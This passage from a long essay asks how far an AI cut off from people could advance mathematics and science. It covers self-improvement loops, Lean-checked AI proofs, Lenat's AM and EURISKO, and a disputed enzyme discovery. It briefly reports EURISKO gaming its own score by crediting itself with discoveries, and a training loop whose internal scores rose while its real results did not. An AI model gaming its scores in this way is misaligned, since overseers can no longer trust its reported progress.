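There are good reasons to be cautious about the finding. Chen and colleagues call it a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". One person classified all 1,250 papers, which are a sample of the field, and 74% of them appeared in 2026, too recently for other researchers to have checked many of the results. The pattern may also partly reflect which subjects researchers have tried most. Experiments with code and mathematics are cheap because programs can check the answers, so researchers run many of them and therefore have more successes.

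*System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 55 self-improvement loops across 22 fields. Of these, 53 were in fields where practitioners can check work by running tests, using simulations or reproducing a reported result. The other two were a loop for robotic manipulation and a narrow one for classifying legal charges. The 33 loops added to the count in August 2026 were all in fields that rely on tests or simulation.

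Tan and colleagues tested whether some fields have fewer loops because models know too little about them, using exam-style questions to measure the models' knowledge. In the 17 fields with the necessary data, those with weaker evaluators had fewer loops even after they controlled for knowledge (partial correlation −0.67). Knowledge had a weaker link to the number of loops once they controlled for the evaluator. Models do reasonably well on exam questions in economics, medicine, law, history and philosophy, but practitioners in these fields have to judge much of the work themselves.

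This makes it less likely that the models' ignorance explains the pattern. But the count only shows where people have built loops, so we can't tell from it what would happen if they tried harder elsewhere. Tan and colleagues also have their own system to promote, which they hope will extend self-improvement to these neglected fields. So far they have tested it only on programming and on science questions with definite answers.

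Few loops are fully closed in any field, though Chen and colleagues don't give a count. They consider A-Evolve-Training the closest published system to an AI that develops its own successor. Over several weeks, with no person in the loop, it repeatedly changed the training data and methods of a 30-billion-parameter language model, ran the training and decided what to keep. Its result ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, with a score of 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry.

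The system detected that its internal test scores were reaching new highs while its external results were not improving, and it began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign. A closed loop needs this kind of correction most, and the example suggests that an AI can sometimes recognize a bad evaluator. But the system needed an external result for comparison, and people had chosen its goal and the range of changes it could try.

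No ranking of evaluators can show whether a goal is still worth pursuing. Chen and colleagues call it "frame lock-in" when a loop has reliable feedback, varied output and stable training but keeps working on the wrong question. A loop can detect other failures from inside, for example by measuring how similar its outputs have become. Frame lock-in is much harder to detect because the scores may keep rising.

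## Mathematics: proving without people and choosing what to prove

The vacuum objection is hardest to defend in mathematics. Mathematics needs no laboratory, and a program can check a proof without human help, so an AI sealed in a data centre could prove theorems for years with very little risk of error. It would still have to choose which theorems to prove. In the past few months, AI systems have claimed to prove, or helped to prove, some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, but people chose nearly all of those conjectures.

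### What a proof checker can confirm

Many of the new results come with a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) recounts. One of de Moura's own examples is the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. In ordinary notation, a proof goes like this:

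1. By definition, *n* is odd if there is a whole number *k* with *n* = 2*k* + 1.
2. To show that *n*² is odd, we therefore need a whole number *m* with *n*² = 2*m* + 1.
3. Take *m* = 2*k*² + 2*k*. Then 2*m* + 1 = 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1 = (2*k* + 1)², which is *n*².

Somebody has to think of 2*k*² + 2*k*, but the rest is routine algebra. Long proofs work the same way. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by one of a fixed set of rules. The check is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the steps, so an AI can make thousands of failed attempts and keep only the proofs that pass.

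The kernel can't check whether the definitions mean what their names suggest. If the file defined "odd" as *n* = 2*k*, Lean would accept a proof that the square of an "odd" number is "odd", although the theorem would be about even numbers. Mathematicians reduce this risk by using definitions from Mathlib, a shared library that experts review.

The biggest test of this system so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Volunteers had confirmed that the theorem matched the statement already in Mathlib, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof.

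Using several checkers is sensible because any one of them may have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw that let Lean accept a bogus proof a few lines long. The developers have since fixed the flaw. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

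Even a perfect check of a proof's code doesn't show that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give the example of the polynomial *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, which is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They wrote a faulty proof of this that factored *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), so the code passed even though the written proof was wrong.

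A proof checker also can't be used to judge whether a theorem was worth proving. Lean would accept a correct proof of the sum of two random 20-digit numbers, just as it would accept a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Who chose the problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of open problems. The research organization Epoch AI put 68 that are still open into a test called FrontierMath Erdős, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in the run with a fixed budget. People chose what the model worked on, since Erdős posed the problems and Epoch selected among them. The low score is useful to weigh against the model's much more famous successes, because Epoch fixed the list before the model tried it, so its failures count too.

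Developers' announcements usually begin with the successes. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing problems. The company said each result cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, shows how much people can do in a run that looks automatic. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. It asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes these steps:

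1. On 1 September the company heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and it set agents to work on all the open ones.
2. Staff gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes question to different groups, asking some to prove that flows stay smooth and others to show that they can break down.
3. Nearly 100 agents settled a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours.
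4. Staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution.
5. They later collected the most useful insights from each group, with the help of the coding tool Codex, and passed them to other groups.

A group of about 10,000 agents found a solution 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet. According to *Scientific American*, the general approach, known as forcing, came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. So the agents had no human proof of the final result, but they had human ideas, a human question and managers. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites an estimate that the same work would have cost a customer about $22 million.

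The Riemann proof was a closer collaboration. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". It supplied key steps, some of which he admits he hasn't mastered.

People did the least in a project to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Anthropic reports that Claude worked largely by itself for eleven days, and that people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, occasional comments on priorities, and some encouragement. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the result was 13 million lines of code and 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which the final proof used 29,500.

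This last figure shows that machines can already choose what to prove in one important sense. The agents chose thousands of intermediate statements, and 97% of them were useful. But the proof they were translating guided these choices and gave them a goal. Choosing to prove Fermat's theorem was a different kind of decision, which mathematicians had made centuries earlier.

Human choice may not have added much in these cases. A sealed model trained on human text wouldn't need good taste to know that the Riemann hypothesis matters, because it would find it at or near the top of lists of open problems. This is the argument from inheritance, which is strongest in mathematics. The agents could probably have picked the Millennium problems themselves, and software could probably have done much of the work of moving agents and sharing ideas. The human contribution would be much harder to replace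 once the inherited problems ran out.

### What mathematicians have confirmed

Independent mathematicians have checked the Riemann proof more thoroughly than the rest. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The checked theorems include a broader version of the hypothesis, for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The Clay institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, but its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing is weak evidence about whether the proof is correct.

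The institute said in September that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. OpenAI's solution allows an outside force to push the fluid, which the official problem permits. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed that a fluid can also reach infinite speed without an outside force, but they haven't yet released a data file that others need to fully check the claim.

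OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof is less certain than its Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues found that one estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function where the corresponding Lean theorem needs five, because the arguments differ. They don't claim the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

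In October OpenAI announced a proof that the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics "exists" in the strict mathematical sense, which is half of another Millennium problem. Five outside physicists convened by the company checked that the Lean statement matched the problem and said they were satisfied. But they wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary language, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

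Much less is settled about the largest release. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. If each group of results corresponds to one problem, the release covers about one in eleven of the problems the model was given. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on it. The company also revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI admitted publishing about half of the results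 without fully verifying them.

Reviewers can't have read all 722 in a day, so the three withdrawals don't show that the error rate is low. An independent advisory group said the collection contained solutions to "hundreds" of open questions but did not endorse the solutions. Outside mathematicians don't seem to have published a count of how many results are correct or how many are important. OpenAI's own selection can't replace such a count, since the company had an obvious interest in publishing a large number.

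Experts have valued some of these results more than others. The physicist Edward Witten called the Yang–Mills proof a "very important milestone" but doubted that it would change how physicists work. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a long-running project to put Fermat's theorem into Lean, said we learned nothing about mathematics from Claude's version. OpenAI says its earlier disproof of a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points has inspired further work. Evidence that others are building on a result takes years to collect, but it will probably be the most informative in the long run, because other people's use of a result is a better sign of its importance than the fame of the problem.

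### Programs that chose their own concepts

Some much older and weaker programs did choose what to study. In 1976 Douglas Lenat, then at Stanford University, completed AM, a program that invented mathematical concepts and looked for patterns in them. It started with 115 simple concepts, such as sets and lists, and about 250 rules of thumb. AM kept a list of possible tasks, scored each for how interesting it looked, did the highest-scoring one, and added any new tasks it suggested. It made conjectures but never proved them.

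AM soon got from sets to numbers, and from there to multiplication and divisors. One of its rules was to look at extreme cases, so it sorted numbers by how many divisors they had:

- Only 1 has a single divisor.
- 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 have exactly two.
- 4, 9, 25 and 49 have exactly three.

AM found that the numbers with three divisors were all squares, and that their square roots had two divisors each. This made the numbers with two divisors, the primes, look interesting. AM then conjectured that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which Christian Goldbach had suggested in 1742. It also picked out numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12 and 24. Lenat hadn't known of any work on them, but Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied them in 1915.

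When the good ideas ran out, Lenat first blamed the program's rules of thumb, which suited sets better than numbers and couldn't change. He then built EURISKO, which could rewrite its own rules but could also fail in new ways as a result. One rule raised its own score by listing itself among the creators of other valuable discoveries. EURISKO helped Lenat win a national war-game tournament in 1981 with an unusual fleet, but he had spent his mornings weeding out its bad ideas and gave himself about 60% of the credit.

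In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown gave a better explanation of why AM stopped making discoveries. AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp and created new concepts by making small changes to old ones. For example, two lists are equal if their first items match and the remaining lists are equal. Deleting the condition about first items makes any two lists of the same length count as equal, which turns the idea of the same list into the idea of the same number.

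Changes like this worked because many basic mathematical ideas are very short programs in Lisp. As AM's concepts became more complicated, their programs got longer, and a small change was much more likely to produce nonsense. AM had been using up the good ideas close to its starting point, many of which Lisp's designers had put there. This is a good historical example of the vacuum objection coming true, but it doesn't show that a system with better ways of forming concepts would also run out of good ideas.

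Critics also questioned whether AM had discovered as much as it seemed to. Ritchie and Hanna argued in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984) that Lenat's published account of the program didn't match what it did, and that some important steps didn't come from the general rules he described. Lenat also interpreted the output. A reader who sees the label "primes" may think of two thousand years of number theory, but AM had only a score and a list of numbers with two divisors. If AM had stopped there, the score alone would not have shown that this list deserved more attention than the others.

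### Putting a number on interest

A language model is better placed than AM because it has read what mathematicians find interesting. A system that had not would need a definition of "interesting" that it could calculate. *Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts Towards an AI Mathematician* (Yoshua Bengio and Nikolay Malkin, 2024) suggests one based on compression, in which a good collection of theorems is a short summary of everything provable, and many other statements can be proved from it in a few steps.

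Here is a simple version of the idea. Let *T* be a library of theorems and *S* a set of statements that we want to prove. Write P(*T*) for the number of steps needed to prove the library, and d(*s*, *T*) for the number of further steps from the library to the statement *s*. The total cost is

C(*T*) = P(*T*) + Σ d(*s*, *T*),

where the sum runs over every *s* in *S*. A new theorem *t* is interesting to the extent that adding it to the library lowers the total:

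I(*t*) = C(*T*) − C(*T* with *t*).

Suppose the library contains only basic arithmetic and we want the sums of the whole numbers from 1 to 10, from 1 to 100 and from 1 to 1,000. Adding them up directly takes 9 + 99 + 999 = 1,107 steps. The formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives each answer in three steps, nine in all. If proving the formula takes 20 steps, its interest is 1,107 − (20 + 9) = 1,078. A proof checker would accept the sum of two random 20-digit numbers, but this result takes one step to prove and doesn't help with anything in *S*, so its interest is −1 and the measure rejects it.

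But if we only want 1 + 2 + 3, direct addition takes two steps, one fewer than using the formula. Proving the formula would then take 20 steps and save none, so its interest falls to −20. The same formula can score differently depending on *S*, which somebody or something has to choose. If *S* is the mathematics that people have already done, the scores depend on human taste. If *S* is everything provable, nearly all of it will be like the random sums, and shortcuts for proving such statements will score well. If *S* is whatever the system plans to prove next, the system can make any project look worthwhile by planning more of the same.

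The same limit explains why the agents on the Fermat project could choose so well what to prove. The original theorem supplied *S*, and an intermediate result was valuable if it helped them prove the theorem.

Difficulty is another possible measure. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that starts with only the axioms of a subject, such as arithmetic or group theory, and learns by making conjectures that it finds hard but can prove. It got better at both making and proving conjectures without learning from human proofs. This is a closed loop, but its measure, like Absolute Zero's reward for setting problems, gives a deep theorem no higher score than an equally hard puzzle.

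A third approach is to search for the measure of interestingness itself. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues used a language model to write and refine scoring rules. With the best of these rules, their system found more of elementary number theory than it did with hand-written ones. This is a clear advance on AM, but the target was still mathematics that people had already found interesting.

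### Does a proof need a reader?

These measures don't require understanding. William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal for his work in geometry, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians exist to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one way to do it. He had learned this from his early work on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He proved a series of major results, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject because they thought he was finishing it. He had given them theorems when they wanted ideas they could work with themselves, so in his later work he spent much more effort explaining.

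Something similar now seems to be happening on a larger scale. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin said OpenAI's October release had "annihilated" his field. This suggests that at least some of the 722 manuscripts concern questions people care about, since mathematicians wouldn't mind losing a field they thought was useless. But another mathematician, who tried to read a manuscript on a problem that had long interested him, said he would have rejected it as a referee because it was so unclear, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*.

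The mathematician Klainerman defends a view close to Thurston's. He thinks AI may take over much of the proving but leave people the choice of questions and the invention of concepts. Work on fifth-degree equations illustrates the difference between proving and inventing concepts. In the 1820s Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve these equations. Évariste Galois then explained why, by relating the question to the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Galois's ideas transformed algebra, while mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof. Klainerman is less convincing when he treats this division of work between AI and people as lasting, because systems like AM already invented concepts, though badly, and far better models may learn to do it well.

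For Thurston, then, a proof that nobody can follow would save mathematicians from looking for a counterexample and might contain good ideas, but the progress would come when someone extracted them. Several mathematicians have reacted this way to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. "We really wanted to know why it was true," James Maynard of the University of Oxford said, and Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand.

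The opposing view is that a theorem's value comes from what follows from it, no matter who understands the proof. Mathematicians have proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis or its broader version, and a correct proof confirms them all at once, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that is always correct if the broader version holds. Eric Bach later showed that for a number *n* it is enough to run the test with each base up to 2(ln *n*)², which is at most about 106,000 bases for a 100-digit number. Anyone can now rely on this test without reading any of the proof's 17 million lines, though the practical gain is small because other proven tests already existed.

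On this view, a proof that no person can understand counts as progress as soon as it passes the check. Its consequences can also be useful to an AI even if they don't matter to any person. For example, a theorem that led to a faster way of multiplying large tables of numbers could speed up an AI's training even if nobody understood why the theorem was true.

The two views may disagree less in practice than in principle, because proofs don't have to stay obscure. Alpöge says his code "is full of garbage" and expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo posted a draft explanation of its methods within two days. Checkers can also help make proofs clearer. When Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs, Johan Commelin led a team that verified it in Lean and simplified it without fully understanding it, according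 to Lean (2026). An AI could do much of this work for its own proofs, though people would still have to say whether an explanation had helped them.

Long isolation would make the problem harder, because people can't use a theorem without understanding at least its statement. The volunteers who checked the Riemann proof could begin with a definition that human experts had already agreed on. A system that had worked alone for the equivalent of centuries might state its best theorems using thousands of concepts it had invented. Lean could still confirm that the proofs were valid, but nobody would know what had been proved until someone learned the concepts.

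## Natural science: what cannot be found without looking

An AI sealed in a data centre can prove theorems, but it can't determine by reasoning alone how quickly a new virus spreads or whether a new alloy will crack. The argument from information is therefore strong in natural science. The disagreement is about how much information a very good thinker would need, and how much of it people have already collected.

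### Physics from a few pictures

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) makes a bold claim for the power of thought. In his story, the average person has an IQ of 140, and the stars begin to flicker. Once a second, a star becomes 256 times brighter or dimmer, and scientists read the changes as binary digits. After about seven weeks they have 4,194,304 digits, or half a megabyte, and the flickering stops for ten years.

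The scientists notice that the digits form a grid, and some suggest that the grid is a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Ten years later a second picture arrives in which the objects have moved, and physicists write equations for the motion. The third picture forces a major revision of those equations. By the fifth, the physicists can predict almost exactly what they will see.

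Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple by webcam would be seriously considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data, but thinks people badly underestimate that limit. Each binary digit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities. Twenty digits could therefore pick out one of a million equally likely theories, and half a megabyte could distinguish between more theories than anyone could ever write down.

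This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the data-processing inequality would keep an isolated AI close to the human level. But the digits must also bear on the question, as Yudkowsky himself points out, and the apple's fall has almost no bearing on general relativity. At 30 frames per second, an apple released in the first frame has fallen about 2.2 centimetres by the third. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity corrects Newton's theory by around one part in a billion, which over 2.2 centimetres is less than the width of an atom. A superintelligence might still think of general relativity because the theory is mathematically natural, but it would think of other theories too, and the video couldn't show which was right.

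Similarly, in Yudkowsky's story, ten years of work on the first picture leave two leading theories, the five-dimensional space and a cellular automaton like the Game of Life. The first 128 digits of the second picture, which arrive in about two minutes, fit the five-dimensional space but none of the leading automaton theories. Yudkowsky's scientists need far less data than real ones do, but they still need new observations.

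### When several theories fit

Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits more than one theory. Le Verrier, who had found Neptune by calculation, ran into it when he turned to Mercury. The planet's orbit was rotating slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, by 43 seconds of arc per century according to later measurements. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, this time close to the Sun. Astronomers named it Vulcan and searched for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. General relativity later accounted for Mercury's motion without an extra planet. Le Verrier had reasoned in much the same way both times, and astronomers needed telescopes to learn that he was right about Neptune and wrong about Vulcan.

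Sometimes a theory leaves a number completely open. The muon is a heavier relative of the electron, which physicists discovered in cosmic rays in 1936. In the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles and every force except gravity, its mass is

*m* = *yv*/√2,

where *v* describes the strength of the Higgs field throughout space, and *y* describes how strongly the muon interacts with that field. No equation in the theory determines *y*. Physicists measure the muon's mass, which is about 106 MeV in their usual units, and work backwards to get a *y* of about 0.0006. The equations would be just as consistent if the muon were twice as heavy. An AI that had only those equations could study them for a million years without learning that a muon is about 207 times as heavy as an electron.

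A deeper theory might one day explain the number. In the early 1980s the physicist Yoshio Koide proposed a formula linking the masses of the electron, the muon and an even heavier relative, the tau:

(*m*ₑ + *m*_μ + *m*_τ) / (√*m*ₑ + √*m*_μ + √*m*_τ)² = 2/3.

Given the measured masses of the electron and the muon, the formula predicts 1,777 MeV for the tau. Experiments at the time gave about 1,784 MeV, but later, more accurate ones gave 1,777. The match is impressive, but physicists still don't know whether the formula reflects a law of nature or is a coincidence. The formula also requires two measured masses to predict the third. An isolated AI might invent a theory that explained all three, but it could probably invent many such theories, and it would need further measurements to choose between them.

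### Old data, simulations and new measurements

An AI without people could still reanalyse data people have already gathered. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers described fish oil as making blood less viscous, while others described unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn cold and numb. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients. Swanson made the connection by reading, which an AI can do much faster. DeepMind's AlphaFold got even more out of old data, learning to predict the shapes of proteins from about 170,000 shapes that experimenters had worked out over several decades.

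Computing power limits how fast an AI can search existing records for discoveries, so a large data centre could do this quickly. But the AI can use only what somebody chose to record, and researchers who collect data to answer one question often leave out what they would need to answer another. The existing record probably still contains a great many discoveries, though nobody knows how many, because people have had too little time to read it all.

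An AI can use simulations to study situations that nobody has observed, if it knows the relevant laws and has enough computing power. The computing power needed can grow extremely fast as the system gets larger. An exact description of *n* interacting quantum particles, each with two possible states, can require 2ⁿ numbers. Fifty particles need about a million billion, and 300 need more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists use approximations to avoid such exact calculations, but they usually check a new one against experiments before they trust it.

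More computing power can't make up for a poor starting measurement either. A faster computer running the same weather model on the same measurements would only produce the same forecast sooner. If forecast errors doubled every two days, even instruments ten times as accurate would keep the forecast useful for less than a week longer, because the errors would return to their old size after 3.3 doublings.

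To make new measurements, an AI without people would need robots, instruments and supplies. Its speed would then depend partly on how fast things happen in the world. Suppose a project takes *r* rounds, each with time *t* for thinking and time *e* for an experiment. The total is

*r*(*t* + *e*).

If a project takes 12 rounds, each with a month of thinking and a month of experiments, it lasts two years. An AI that thought a thousand times faster would still need just over one year. It could shorten this by choosing more informative experiments or by running independent experiments at the same time. But it would need at least five years to learn how many patients survive for five years after a treatment, unless it found an earlier sign that reliably predicted survival. Somebody would already have to have followed patients for five years to establish that the sign was reliable.

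The time an experiment takes varies a great deal. Bacteria can divide every 20 minutes, and many chemical reactions finish in seconds. An AI with its own laboratory could probably transform some parts of chemistry long before it made comparable progress on ageing.

### A model that has never read Einstein

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of how far a model can get with old data. Developers would train it only on material from before 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The theory is a good choice because Einstein needed hardly any new measurements in those four years. By 1911 the record already contained Mercury's unexplained motion, special relativity and Riemann's geometry of curved spaces. Einstein had also already had the idea that somebody in a small closed box can't distinguish gravity from acceleration.

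Klainerman asks what "gradient" leads from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity. He doubts that training, which improves a system step by step towards a target people have supplied, could produce a new conceptual framework. Mercury's motion gives a partial answer, because a system could try to reduce the error of 43 seconds of arc in the Newtonian prediction. But assuming an extra planet would also reduce that error, so the error alone doesn't lead to Einstein's theory. A model that passed Hassabis's test would be a much better answer to Klainerman.

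Researchers have begun to build models with early cut-off dates. In 2025 a group including the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth introduced Ranke-4B, a family of models with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946. They built it mainly to study how people in the past saw the world, not to attempt the physics test. In 2026 Michael Hla trained a small model on text from before 1900 and then described the results of later experiments to it. It sometimes answered that light comes in definite quantities of energy, and it suggested a local equivalence between gravity and acceleration. Hla saw these answers as glimpses of intuition and thought the model was too small to reason meaningfully.

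In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released Talkie, a larger model with 13 billion parameters, trained on English text published before 1931. When they showed it example programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, it could write a few very simple programs. Given a program that encoded a message by shifting its letters, for example, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This shows that a model can make some use of ideas newer than its training text, but the step is far smaller than the one from Newton to Einstein.

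No model appears to have passed Hassabis's test yet. We can infer little from the failures so far about what a larger model could do, because these models are small and the supply of old text is limited. A success would also be hard to interpret. Libraries sometimes misdate documents, and old books may have modern introductions. Talkie learned some details of the Second World War even though its developers tried to filter out later text, so a similar model might have learned some relativity too.

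The examiners would also know which theory they hoped to see. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published another theory of gravity that was compatible with special relativity. A model could have arrived at this theory instead, with good reasons to favor it. It could then have rejected the theory by checking it against Mercury's orbit, which the theory gets wrong. Nordström's theory also implies that gravity doesn't bend starlight, and astronomers had to wait for the solar eclipse of 1919 to see that it does.

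### Whose discovery was ART?

It is even harder to know what a commercial model had read before it made a discovery. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) presented the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. It credited the discovery to Claude, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes, so a similar system might be very useful.

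The search looked for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists usually search large databases with programs that sort genes by features chosen in advance, which can miss anything unexpected. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, wanted to know whether language models could notice oddities as a human expert does. The work went as follows:

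1. Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to look for new systems and suggested uncharacterized genes next to the enzymes as a clue. They didn't mention repeated DNA, according to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*.
2. About 950 agents searched the database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for the enzyme and selected 20 candidates for closer study, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* says would have taken an expert weeks or months.
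3. One agent read a stretch of DNA beside an unusual group of these genes and noticed a repeating pattern. It measured the repeats, compared them with known systems and wrote a report for people to review.
4. Human scientists carried out the laboratory experiments.

Anthropic named the system ART. It consists of the enzyme, a neighbouring gene and a series of repeats, and it occurs in unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. Nobody knows what it does. As SMARTmania notes, it lacks the genes that make CRISPR's cutting proteins, and Anthropic's team hasn't yet shown that the enzyme is active. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released.

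Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that a 2021 paper had already described such an enzyme in one of these viruses, along with a stretch of DNA beside its gene that doesn't code for a protein. Anthropic claims that Claude was the first to recognize the repeats in that stretch and connect them with the neighbouring gene.

A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the claim. He said his group had studied these enzymes for four years and had identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year earlier. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had been sharing its research with Claude. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог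 Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes, and worried that Anthropic had used them to train later models. He also said his group had analysed the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic said its AI had found by itself.

Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team couldn't see those conversations. If this is right, Claude probably rediscovered something that the Copenhagen group knew but hadn't published. Both sides could then be telling the truth, because Anthropic claims priority over published work, while Mestre describes what his group knew privately. Rediscovery is plausible because the agents and the Copenhagen group could look at the same public data. According to Amodei, a team at Stanford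 University also independently described a comparable but distinct system.

The transcripts of the run provide some evidence for Anthropic's account. Yoon and colleagues report that they show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognizing the repeats. They also found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, which suggests that Claude noticed the pattern by reading the sequence. But neither finding rules out help from something Claude had learned in training. A person who had once heard about the repeats might also look at the right stretch of DNA and sincerely report noticing them.

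Outsiders with access to the training data could search it for Mestre's drafts or other descriptions of the system. If they found any, they could train a copy of the model without them and see whether it still found the system. That would be expensive, and they would need several runs because the first success may have been lucky. Without such a check, outsiders have to rely largely on Anthropic's word, and the company has an obvious interest in the answer.

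Even if Claude had never encountered Mestre's work, the agents would not have made the discovery without people. Other scientists had collected the viruses, sequenced their DNA and built the databases. Anthropic's scientists had chosen the enzyme and suggested where to look. The agents themselves searched a vast amount of old data and noticed something they hadn't been told to look for. That is an advance on a program that can find only what its designers expected, but it is also what an AI with a large stock of human data should do best.

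### Experiments chosen by a model

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a project in which an AI analysed existing measurements and also chose new ones to make. They connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and asked it to lower the cost of making protein outside living cells. This is done by breaking cells open and mixing their protein-making machinery with nutrients and other chemicals, and the cost depends heavily on the recipe.

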